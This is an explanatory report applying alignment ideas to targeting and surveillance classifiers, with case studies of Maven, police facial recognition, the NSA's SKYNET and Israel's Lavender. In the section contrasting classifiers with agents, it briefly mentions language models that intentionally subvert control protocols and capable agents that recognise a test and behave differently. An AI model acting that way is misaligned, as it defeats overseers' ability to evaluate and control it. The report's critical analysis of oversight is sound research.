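# Alignment concepts applied to classifiers in targeting and surveillance

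## How classifiers enter targeting and surveillance decisions

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, a face or a phone record, to a category or gives it a score. Armed forces use classifiers to find weapons in satellite pictures and to pick out people whose behaviour resembles that of suspected fighters. Police forces use them to match faces against lists of wanted people. In most of these cases a person formally decides whether to strike, stop or arrest, and the classifier is part of a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends the decision. These systems are now common. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters that run American operations) held licences for Maven Smart System, the best-known American example.

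AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Most of it concerns generative models, which produce text or images, and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Classifiers are simpler, but four problems from alignment research also apply to them. People have to state what the system should look for (specification) and be able to check and correct its output (oversight). Its stated confidence should match how often it is right (calibration), and it should keep working when conditions change or an opponent interferes (robustness).

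### Detectors, matchers and suspicion scores

Object detectors mark the places in an image that resemble a class of object in their training data. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses a detector called Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting (BAS-T). Corps targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo writes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that BAS-T searches hundreds of kilometres of satellite imagery at once for missile launchers, towed guns, radars, ships and other equipment.

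Identity matchers compare one face with many stored ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes how British police run such a search. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, the "probe image", and the algorithm returns a candidate list of the most similar stored images. One setting caps the number of candidates, and another sets how similar a stored image must be to appear.

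Systems that score people for suspicion rely on data about their behavior and contacts rather than an image of a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the Israeli military's Lavender as a database that computes a risk score for each person from phone calls, message metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. This description rests mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says a human operator must approve any lethal action.

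These systems differ most in how anyone could discover that an output is wrong. A second analyst can look at the same picture and see a grain lorry where the detector marked a launcher. A police officer can check a stopped man's identity by asking for his papers. But membership of an armed group is not visible in a phone record, and the examples used to define it may themselves be doubtful. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such a system can flag a person as a potential target because his pattern of life correlates with that of other *suspected* targets. The person's real status, or ground truth, may never be known.

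### One nomination, from image to strike

The targeting chain is the series of steps from collecting data to a strike and its assessment. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. In the procedure that the Field Artillery Association account describes, computer vision algorithms process the image, and their detections appear on a live map layer in Maven Smart System that the whole staff can see. The account mentions no threshold, the score above which a system raises an alert or puts something on a list, but somebody has to choose one, because a detector that marked every faint resemblance would produce more detections than its users could review. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their decisions are used to refine the model. The staff then vet and validate the target against a list of valuable target types, selection standards and an attack guidance matrix, all of which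 the commander has approved beforehand. The target then enters a prioritised queue in a tool called Target Workbench, and from there goes to the software that directs artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that Maven Smart System automates this last transfer of target data and fire orders once a person has approved it.

The corps carried out this entire chain in an exercise in January 2023. Its staff detected training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, an artillery brigade fired live rounds, and a B-52 dropped live bombs.

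Wood and colleagues distinguish between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. A system processes intelligence when it turns raw data into something analysts can use, such as a mark on a map that reads "launcher, probable." It nominates a target when it proposes a person, building or object as a candidate for attack, for example by adding it to a queue of things to hit. Wood and colleagues note that both outputs can contain exactly the same mistake and that only their significance differs. They worry more about nomination because it lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die, and because the way a recommendation appears on a screen can dispose people to accept it. A system can easily move from the first role into the second. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which they class under intelligence processing, also issues recommendations and threat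 notifications that could feed directly into strikes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, sets out the procedure for planned strikes. Analysts open an electronic folder on a possible target and add it to a list of "target development nominations". Once they have added enough detail, it becomes a candidate target. A validation board then checks that it fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Subordinate commanders put forward the validated targets they want to engage, planners match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools and other protected places. The same standards apply to targets that appear at short notice, but the doctrine allows for staff knowing less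 about them before an attack.

Vetting by intelligence agencies is optional in this procedure, and happens only when the commander considers a target at high risk of mischaracterisation or thinks it may have civilian as well as military uses. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. The doctrine limits vetting because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies. This is a defensible way to use scarce analysts, but it depends on someone suspecting an error in advance, and a false detection that looks clean gives no one a reason to suspect it.

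### The same steps in a police search

Live facial recognition follows a similar chain in a few seconds. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, sets out the steps. Officers compile a watchlist for each deployment. A camera films passers-by, and the software compares each face with the watchlist and produces an alert when a comparison scores above the threshold. An officer then "adjudicates" the alert, considering factors such as poor light or a covered head, and decides whether to approach the person. A senior officer, usually a superintendent or above, authorises the deployment, so the highest-ranking approval comes before the software has produced any output, as it does with the artillery commander's pre-approved criteria.

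Searches made after the event give officers more room to shape the result. Garvie (2023), writing for American defence lawyers, divides them into five steps and finds a source of error in each. An officer chooses the probe photo, which may be blurred. Someone selects the database, and if the right person is not in it, every match will be wrong. Many systems let users edit the photo first, and investigators have pasted another person's eyes over a subject's closed ones. The algorithm then searches, and an officer reviews the candidates. Garvie thinks this last step, which agencies present as the safeguard, may be the riskiest, because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and the algorithm has selected the faces that are hardest to tell apart. Most US agencies treat the result as an investigative lead, which does not by itself justify an arrest.

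A reviewer's workload depends on whether they review a fixed number of top candidates, whatever their scores, or only those who score above a threshold. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasted these two policies in a slide presentation. With a fixed number, the officer always has somebody to look at, even when the person sought is not in the database, while a threshold can produce an empty list.

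### Error rates and what they leave out

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of people or objects outside the sought category that it flags, and its miss rate is the share inside the category that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. In the National Physical Laboratory test, Idemia's algorithm made no errors at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. At a threshold of 2010, it wrongly returned a match in 5% of searches for people who were not in the database, while at 7727 it failed in 5% of searches for people who were. The test photographs were generally good, and the laboratory warns that forces may need to adjust the threshold for the poorer images used in real investigations.

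Neither rate answers the question a reviewer faces, which is how likely it is that this flagged case is a correct one. That figure is precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how common the sought category is in the population searched. Write p for the base rate, T for the share of true cases found (one minus the miss rate) and F for the false positive rate. Of all the items searched, a fraction pT are true and flagged, while a fraction (1 − p)F are false and flagged. So:

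precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Take an invented detector that searches 10,000 vehicles for missile launchers and finds 90% of those present.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same detector with the same error rates. Nine in ten of its flags are right near a front line with many launchers, but more than nine in ten are wrong in a quiet province. The middle row uses a 90% recognition rate and one false alert per 1,000 people, the values in the College of Policing's explanation of its measures. If one passer-by in 1,000 were on the watchlist, slightly more than half of the alerts would be false.

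Published error rates also have denominators that are easy to miss. The College of Policing divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past the camera. That number includes people on the watchlist, which makes almost no difference while they are rare. The National Physical Laboratory counts errors per search, and each search covers about 180,000 stored images. A larger database contains more lookalikes, so a rate measured on one database does not apply to a larger one. Misses are harder to count because nobody knows who passed undetected. British police forces estimate them by putting officers on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd. An army can run a similar test with its own equipment on a range, but this measures the miss rate only for that equipment in those conditions.

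### Four ideas from alignment research

**Specification** means stating what a system should detect or optimise so that it matches what people want. *The Missing Layer* (2026) describes it as expressing what people want and don't want from an agent in a form that the system can mechanically check. Nobody writes such a statement for most classifiers. Labelled examples determine what they detect instead, and *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) locates the "underlying specifications" of AI systems in their training data. When what people want to detect is hard to observe, designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In peacetime, changing address often may be a fair proxy for hiding from an army, but in a city under bombardment, families who have lost their homes also move often.

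**Oversight** is people's ability to check a system's outputs and to correct or stop it. Much current alignment practice depends on it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's ratings, relies on a person's ability to judge whether an output is correct. BAS-T depends on human judgment in the same way, on a smaller scale. If an analyst accepts a false detection, the model is then trained on that error.

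*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two different definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Human attention is especially scarce in targeting. In an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an Hour", the XVIII Airborne Corps injects thousands of detections to put analysts under stress. A single reviewer working at that pace would have 3.6 seconds per decision, though the published account does not give the number of analysts who share the work. *Comprehension Audits* reports that there is no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, so alignment research has few ready-made methods for handling this volume of decisions.

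Superhuman skill is less of an issue for these classifiers, but their outputs are often hard for a supervisor to check. An analyst can tell whether a picture shows a launcher by looking at it, but may find nothing to confirm or refute a suspicion score built from months of phone data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes "amplified oversight" for comparable cases, in which the AI system helps explain its outputs to its overseers. For a suspicion score, that might mean listing the calls and contacts that raised it. The reviewer can still make mistakes when combining this evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in safety research, individually correct results can produce a false overall judgement if people misjudge how far their uncertainties are correlated. Similarly, call records, location and contacts may look like three separate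 indications of guilt, but if they all come from one handset that has changed hands, they share a single error.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that cases scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Many scores in this field are not probabilities at all. An Idemia score of 3500 ranks a candidate by similarity and doesn't show how often such candidates are the right person. Percentages can mislead more, because they look like probabilities. Garvie cites a comparison between a "75% match" and an eyewitness who is 75% sure, which would hold only if three in four such matches were correct. Calibration also depends on where a system is used. A detector that reported 91% confidence would be well calibrated in the launcher-filled area of the table but badly overconfident in the quiet province, even though the software was the same. Researchers can measure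 the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only with ground truth.

**Robustness** means keeping performance when conditions change or an adversary interferes. One such change is distribution shift, where the data a system processes in use differs from the data it was built on. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that scans intercepted speech and may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because it was trained on speech from elsewhere. An adversary can interfere before deployment by corrupting the training data, or use older methods such as camouflage and control of radio emissions, which Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine already lists among the countermeasures that analysts should weigh.

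### What classifiers lack and what they share with agents

Much alignment research addresses dangers that these classifiers do not pose. A face matcher has no plan, no goal beyond the current comparison and no model of the officer reading its output, so it cannot try to deceive that officer. "Control" protocols, which *Comprehension Audits* describes as defences against language models that intentionally subvert them, would serve no purpose for a satellite image detector, which has no intentions. This helps testers, because a fixed classifier processes test images and operational images in the same way, whereas a capable agent might recognise a test and behave differently. The measured error rates will hold in use if the test cases resemble the operational ones.

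Classifiers and agents both learn from proxies, encounter conditions that their training did not cover, and may be overseen by people who check too little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misalignment as harmful outputs produced for intrinsic reasons that the designer or user would not endorse. This definition does not require intent, so a suspicion score that rises because a displaced family has moved three times would qualify, provided that the system's designers would reject that reason if they saw it.

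The distinction between classifiers and generative models applies to components, and a finished product may contain both. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel are not foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. But Wood and colleagues describe decision-support products in which language models draft briefings for analysts, and Blanchard and Bruun mention a company that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. A classifier's output may therefore reach the commander through a generative model's summary, and concerns about generative models then apply to that summary.

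### Why the whole chain is the unit to judge

When a detector is used for decision support, a false positive causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun contrast this with an autonomous weapon, where the same mistake can lead directly to an attack. They conclude that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

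The precision formula extends to include that person. Let a be the share of correct flags that the reviewer keeps, and b the share of wrong flags that the reviewer lets through:

precision after review = pTa / (pTa + (1 − p)Fb)

In the top row of the table, a reviewer who keeps every real launcher and rejects four in five wrong flags raises precision from 8% to 31%, while one who rejects only one in ten raises it to 9%. The classifier and its published error rates would be the same in both cases, but the first reviewer would send about 20 false targets onward and the second about 90.

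Testing the software alone cannot measure b, and neither can testing reviewers on ordinary material, because in practice they see the cases the classifier selects, which look most like what it was built to find. Haste also matters, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats as a central risk of military decision support. Evaluators have seldom tested the software and its reviewers together. Garvie wrote in 2023 that no study had comprehensively evaluated the algorithm and human reviewer together as criminal investigations use them, and the National Physical Laboratory excluded officers' review from its 2025 test. The College of Policing more usefully defines the accuracy of live facial recognition as that of the technology and the human decision combined.

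*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment is not a property of any single component of a system. It treats human approval as one more component, to be judged by whether it changes outcomes. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stressed that the humans using a system must comply with the law, and that the system cannot do so for them. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) adds that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on technological performance than on the discipline and judgement with which people build algorithmic tools into their decisions.

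Judging the whole chain also makes it possible to locate a fault. A strike on the wrong building might begin with an old photograph, a threshold set for a different region, a mislabelled training example or a reviewer with 40 alerts waiting, and retraining the model would address only the mislabelled example. Procurement rules do not yet account for the whole chain. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a hypothetical targeting program under the Pentagon's software purchasing rules. It found extensive guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed step at which anyone must verify, before development proceeds, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

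## SKYNET: searching phone records for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. American agencies had good reason to look for couriers, because the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his phone calls (The Intercept, 2015).

Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two slide presentations that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in May 2015. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a research briefing dated 5 June 2012, describes its results as preliminary. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* document (2015) covers the wider system that produced travel reports for analysts. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the programme.

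### From call records to a score

SKYNET used metadata, which records where a phone was and when it made or received calls, but not what was said. The NSA obtained these records from major Pakistani telecom companies. Its analysts searched about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers or SIM cards, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Later accounts often described these as 55 million people, but one person can use several SIM cards, and the NSA regarded frequent swapping as suspicious.

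The analysts computed 80 features for these phones. One was the number of mobile phone cells a phone had used, which was higher for known couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day. The analysts were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways", and they stressed that they did not start from a known suspect and follow his calls outward.

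The analysts' first detector averaged the features of seven known couriers' phones into one profile and scored every other phone by its closeness to that profile. In early experiments, its equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where the false positive rate equals the miss rate) was 10–20%. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers' phones only with phones that had stayed in the region. At a setting that missed half the couriers, two versions of this detector flagged 20% and 43% of ordinary phones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

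The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees into a score. Each tree learns a series of yes-or-no questions about the features from a random part of the training data. At the same 50% miss rate, the random forest flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the share of ordinary phones flagged fell to 0.008%.

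### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

Even a false positive rate of 0.008% gives about 4,400 wrong flags when applied to 55 million phones. The number of correct flags depends on how many couriers there were, and the analysts gave no estimate. The table uses the precision formula from the previous section with invented numbers of couriers, and assumes each courier had one phone.

| Assumed couriers | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
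|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.008% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |

Half the flags would be right only if there were about 8,800 couriers. Al-Qaeda's senior leadership surely had far fewer, so the top two rows are more realistic than the third.

Whether 10% precision is a good result depends on how the flags are used. A randomly chosen phone would have a 1 in 55,000 chance of belonging to one of the 1,000 couriers, and a flagged phone would have a 1 in 10 chance. That is an enormous gain for an agency deciding which phones to examine. It would be indefensible as grounds for an attack, because nine of every ten people selected would not be couriers. Reviewers who kept every real courier would have to reject nearly 99% of the wrong flags to raise precision to 90%.

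Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, make a similar point by comparing SKYNET with a spam filter, for which a false positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good. They also calculate that SKYNET may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. That figure uses the 0.18% rate, which the analysts had already improved on. It also assumes that the NSA flagged every phone above the threshold that finds half the couriers, which the briefing does not show. When the analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million phones, they examined the 500 highest scorers, so that list could contain at most 500 errors.

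Reviewing everyone who scores above a threshold can overwhelm an agency, even at an error rate the public would accept. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed attitudes to traveller screening in the European Union and estimated that people would accept a false positive rate of 12.7% for air travel. At that rate, officials across the EU would have to make about 140,000 manual checks a day.

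### Testing on seven couriers

These calculations assume that the NSA's error rates are correct, but those rates are based on the phones of seven known couriers. For each of the seven phones, the analysts trained the random forest to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones, then checked how highly it scored the one they had left out. For the ordinary phones, they used 100,000 chosen at random, which they assumed did not belong to couriers.

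Testing the model on a seventh phone that it has not seen is a sensible precaution. It gives some protection against the patterns that a model with 80 features and six positive examples will find by luck. If a feature has nothing to do with being a courier and divides the population in half, all six couriers will fall on the same side of it one time in 32. Among 80 such features, two or three would look like perfect markers of a courier.

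Seven test cases are too few to measure a miss rate accurately. Each phone shifts the rate by 14 percentage points, and the rate cannot be exactly 50% because half of seven is not a whole number. If the model found four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of couriers it would find in general runs from 18% to 90%. With 1,000 couriers, precision would be between about 4% and 17%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because 0.008% of 100,000 phones is only eight phones. With chance variation in a count that small, the number of wrong flags in the full population could be anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700.

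Brain imaging researchers have the same problem with larger samples. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found that this kind of testing gives errors of about ±10 percentage points even with 100 samples, and that the usual estimate of the error is far too small.

The test data may also have overlapped with the training data. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that if the NSA trained and tested its model on the same records, its assessment of the model was worthless, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The hold-out procedure partly addresses this objection, but information could still have leaked in several ways. The seven examples were pairs of phone and SIM numbers, and two pairs might have belonged to one man, in which case the model was trained on one of his phones before being tested on the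 other. The examples added from intelligence reports might have included other phones used by the same seven couriers. The briefing is also unclear on whether the 100,000 ordinary phones used to count false positives were in the training data. If they were, the reported false positive rate could be far too low, since a random forest can come close to memorising the cases it learns from.

The added examples were also of doubtful quality. The analysts took phone numbers from reports that mentioned couriers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Nobody had to confirm that the owners were couriers, and couriers with unremarkable travel patterns would have been left out. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) warn in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that if a shortage of known terrorists is made up with people from inaccurate watch lists, the model will inherit the lists' errors.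 In the NSA's test, the extra examples cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than 20, but the model did slightly worse on a measure that rewards placing the held-out couriers near the very top of the ranking.

Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but he objected to the validation and to training data that he considered too scarce and unrepresentative. The seven couriers were ones the United States had identified. Other couriers may have escaped notice because they used their phones differently, so testing a model on the seven cannot show how many of the others it would miss.

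The analysts also checked the 500 highest-scoring phones among the 55 million. Of these, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have contained fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is evidence that the score picked up something that interested the NSA, but a tasked phone is not necessarily a courier's phone. The random figure implies that the NSA was already watching around 70,000 phones in this population, and The Intercept notes that the names visible in the briefing include members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The briefing gives no way to tell whether the other 479 phones belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers.

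### Ahmad Zaidan

The briefing showcased the result for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. Hosni and Vulpiani write that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being an al-Qaeda courier, but the NSA claimed only that his phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide shows his photograph, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists his employer as Al Jazeera.

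Zaidan denies belonging to either group. The slide also gives him a number from a US terrorism watch list, and The Intercept infers from this that the government had listed him before SKYNET ranked him. So the classifier probably did not create the accusation. The analysts seem to have treated his high score as a success because it matched his existing label, but the briefing offers no evidence for that label.

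Zaidan's work as a reporter could easily explain his score. It took him to places where militants lived, and he received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. A reporter who travels to meet militants can leave phone records very similar to those of a courier who carries their letters. Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015).

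This is a failure of specification. The NSA wanted to find couriers but searched for a proxy, courier-like use of a phone, which Zaidan may well have matched. A more accurate classifier of the same kind might have ranked him even higher. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that he certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda, because he interviewed its leader, but they doubt that any classification technique could infer from such data whether a person shares the organisation's goals. His phone might even have led the NSA to bin Laden. Bin Laden worried about that, and wrote in 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", without their knowledge.

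People with unusual jobs are also more likely to match suspicious patterns by coincidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, so the average innocent person matches five. Matching 15 attributes named in advance would be practically impossible, but the system counts any 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226.

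Now suppose somebody travels more and meets more people, doubling the chance of each match to 1%. By the same formula, that person's risk of a false flag rises from about 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 12, roughly a 370-fold increase. SKYNET's random forest did not simply count matches, and real attributes are not independent as they are in this calculation, so these figures do not apply to SKYNET itself. But the reasoning suggests why false positives would fall mostly on reporters, traders, drivers and others who travel a lot for work.

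### Leads or targets

The most heated argument about SKYNET is over whether its use led to anyone's death. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica quoted that remark alongside the SKYNET slides and suggested that many of the people killed may have been innocent. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says his most helpful point was the question of whether, and how, anyone used SKYNET's output to choose targets.

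The slides support Robbins's caution. Neither presentation records a strike ordered on the classifier's output. The second lists the courier models as one of many inputs, with others such as repeated SIM swapping and phones that only receive calls. It also specifies a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that he had no standing to sue, noting that he had not alleged that a drone strike had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The ruling concerned Zaidan's allegations, and the government did not have to disclose how it used the programme.

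On this evidence, the claim that SKYNET caused thousands of deaths is unsupported. Just Security thinks metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources that informed analysts and commanders, but does not find this entirely reassuring, because doubt can enter at many points and responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but the US Defense Department, in its manual at the time, denied that this legal presumption existed. Just Security also says that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

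A human reviewer would have helped only by using evidence that the classifier did not already have. The checks that the second presentation gives analysts all use phone records. Analysts look for shared routes, meeting places, common contacts and shared handsets, then repeat the procedure with any phones they find. An analyst who did this with Zaidan's phone would have found more travel and more militants among his contacts, and could have become more confident that he was a courier. His published interviews would have suggested that he travelled and contacted militants as a journalist.

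## Lavender and the Gospel: nominating people and buildings in Gaza

Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) are two data systems that Israeli intelligence has used during the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Lavender nominates people as targets, and the Gospel nominates buildings. Several Israeli officers say that Lavender's scores led to many strikes, whereas no public record shows that a SKYNET score led to one.

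Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The Israeli military denies their central claims. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, but the often-quoted claim that an officer spent "20 seconds" on each target comes from only one. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that he wants at least three sources for a serious claim when he has only testimony.

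### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Intelligence staff cross-checked the evidence of each man's rank, found his address and worked out when he was home. After 7 October the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, and the list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, according to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B.

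Lavender supplied the missing names. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it compared nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with them, rating each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. In that machine, a person's score would rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or got a new phone every few months.

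In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their study of Lavender. Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both militants and people known not to be militants. In positive-unlabelled learning, only the confirmed militants have labels. Everyone else is a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants, and the model estimates how closely each of them resembles the confirmed cases. The software then converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 100.

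A score of 80 on that scale need not mean an 80% chance of being a militant. Suppose the known militants are a random sample of all militants, and write c for the share that Israel knows about. For a person with a given set of features, the model estimates the left-hand side of this equation:

chance of being a known militant = c × chance of being a militant

Dividing by c would give a calibrated probability, but c depends on the total number of militants, which Israeli intelligence was still trying to find out. The assumption of a random sample is also doubtful. If Israel had mostly tracked senior men, the model learned the contacts and phone habits of commanders and was then used to identify foot soldiers by their similarity to commanders, which is an example of distribution shift. And without a set of confirmed civilians, nobody could measure the false positive rate directly.

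Some of the labels were also questionable. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Including them would also raise the model's scores for other civilians who communicate as they do. Officers reported that Lavender wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

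One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether a former member does. Both questions concern whom soldiers may lawfully attack. More data would not answer them, and somebody has to settle them before training starts. If the testimony is right, the team settled them by choosing whose records to include in the training data.

### Twenty seconds, then a house

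The sources said that about two weeks into the war, the military allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the system had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. Officers still had to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings have no women, but they could do this by listening to the target's voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

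Officers checked Lavender's flags by listening for a male voice, and what they checked mattered more than how long they took. They would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but if he had given it to his son or brother, they would hear a man and approve the strike. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to another man. Suppose that 90% of Lavender's flags were correct, that a fifth of the wrong ones fell on women, and that officers caught every one of those. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%, and it would rise no further if officers spent an hour listening for a male voice.

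A fuller check was possible but would have taken much longer. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. Another source defended the shortcut because he thought junior militants, unlike senior commanders, were not worth an officer's time. He accepted that the military would sometimes attack the wrong person as a result.

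Officers then copied names into tracking software. Several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track, and one source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

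Errors in location add to errors in the score. If 90% of the tracked men were militants and 90% of them were at home when the bomb fell, about one strike in five would fail to hit a militant. The officers said some strikes hit houses the target had already left, because nobody had checked in real time. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another military tool that relied on phone location data to monitor whether residents had left northern Gaza. Lost, broken or shared phones would cause errors in that tool too.

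The sources disagree about how long this went on and how many strikes followed, though they agree much more about the procedure. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped to save munitions. That would be before, or just as, the military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. Abraham says on the podcast that for many months the only supervision, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths, was checking that the target was male.

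### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) responded to these reports in a statement that they last updated in October 2026. They say it is completely false that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously, and completely false that the military uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

According to the statement, a trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, and the rules forbid approving strikes by category. The statement describes the Gospel as a tool that combines datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research, and says the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion. The statement describes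 Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole ground for targeting him. The IDF say they need such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its assets among civilians. They also say that the tools reduce analysts' errors.

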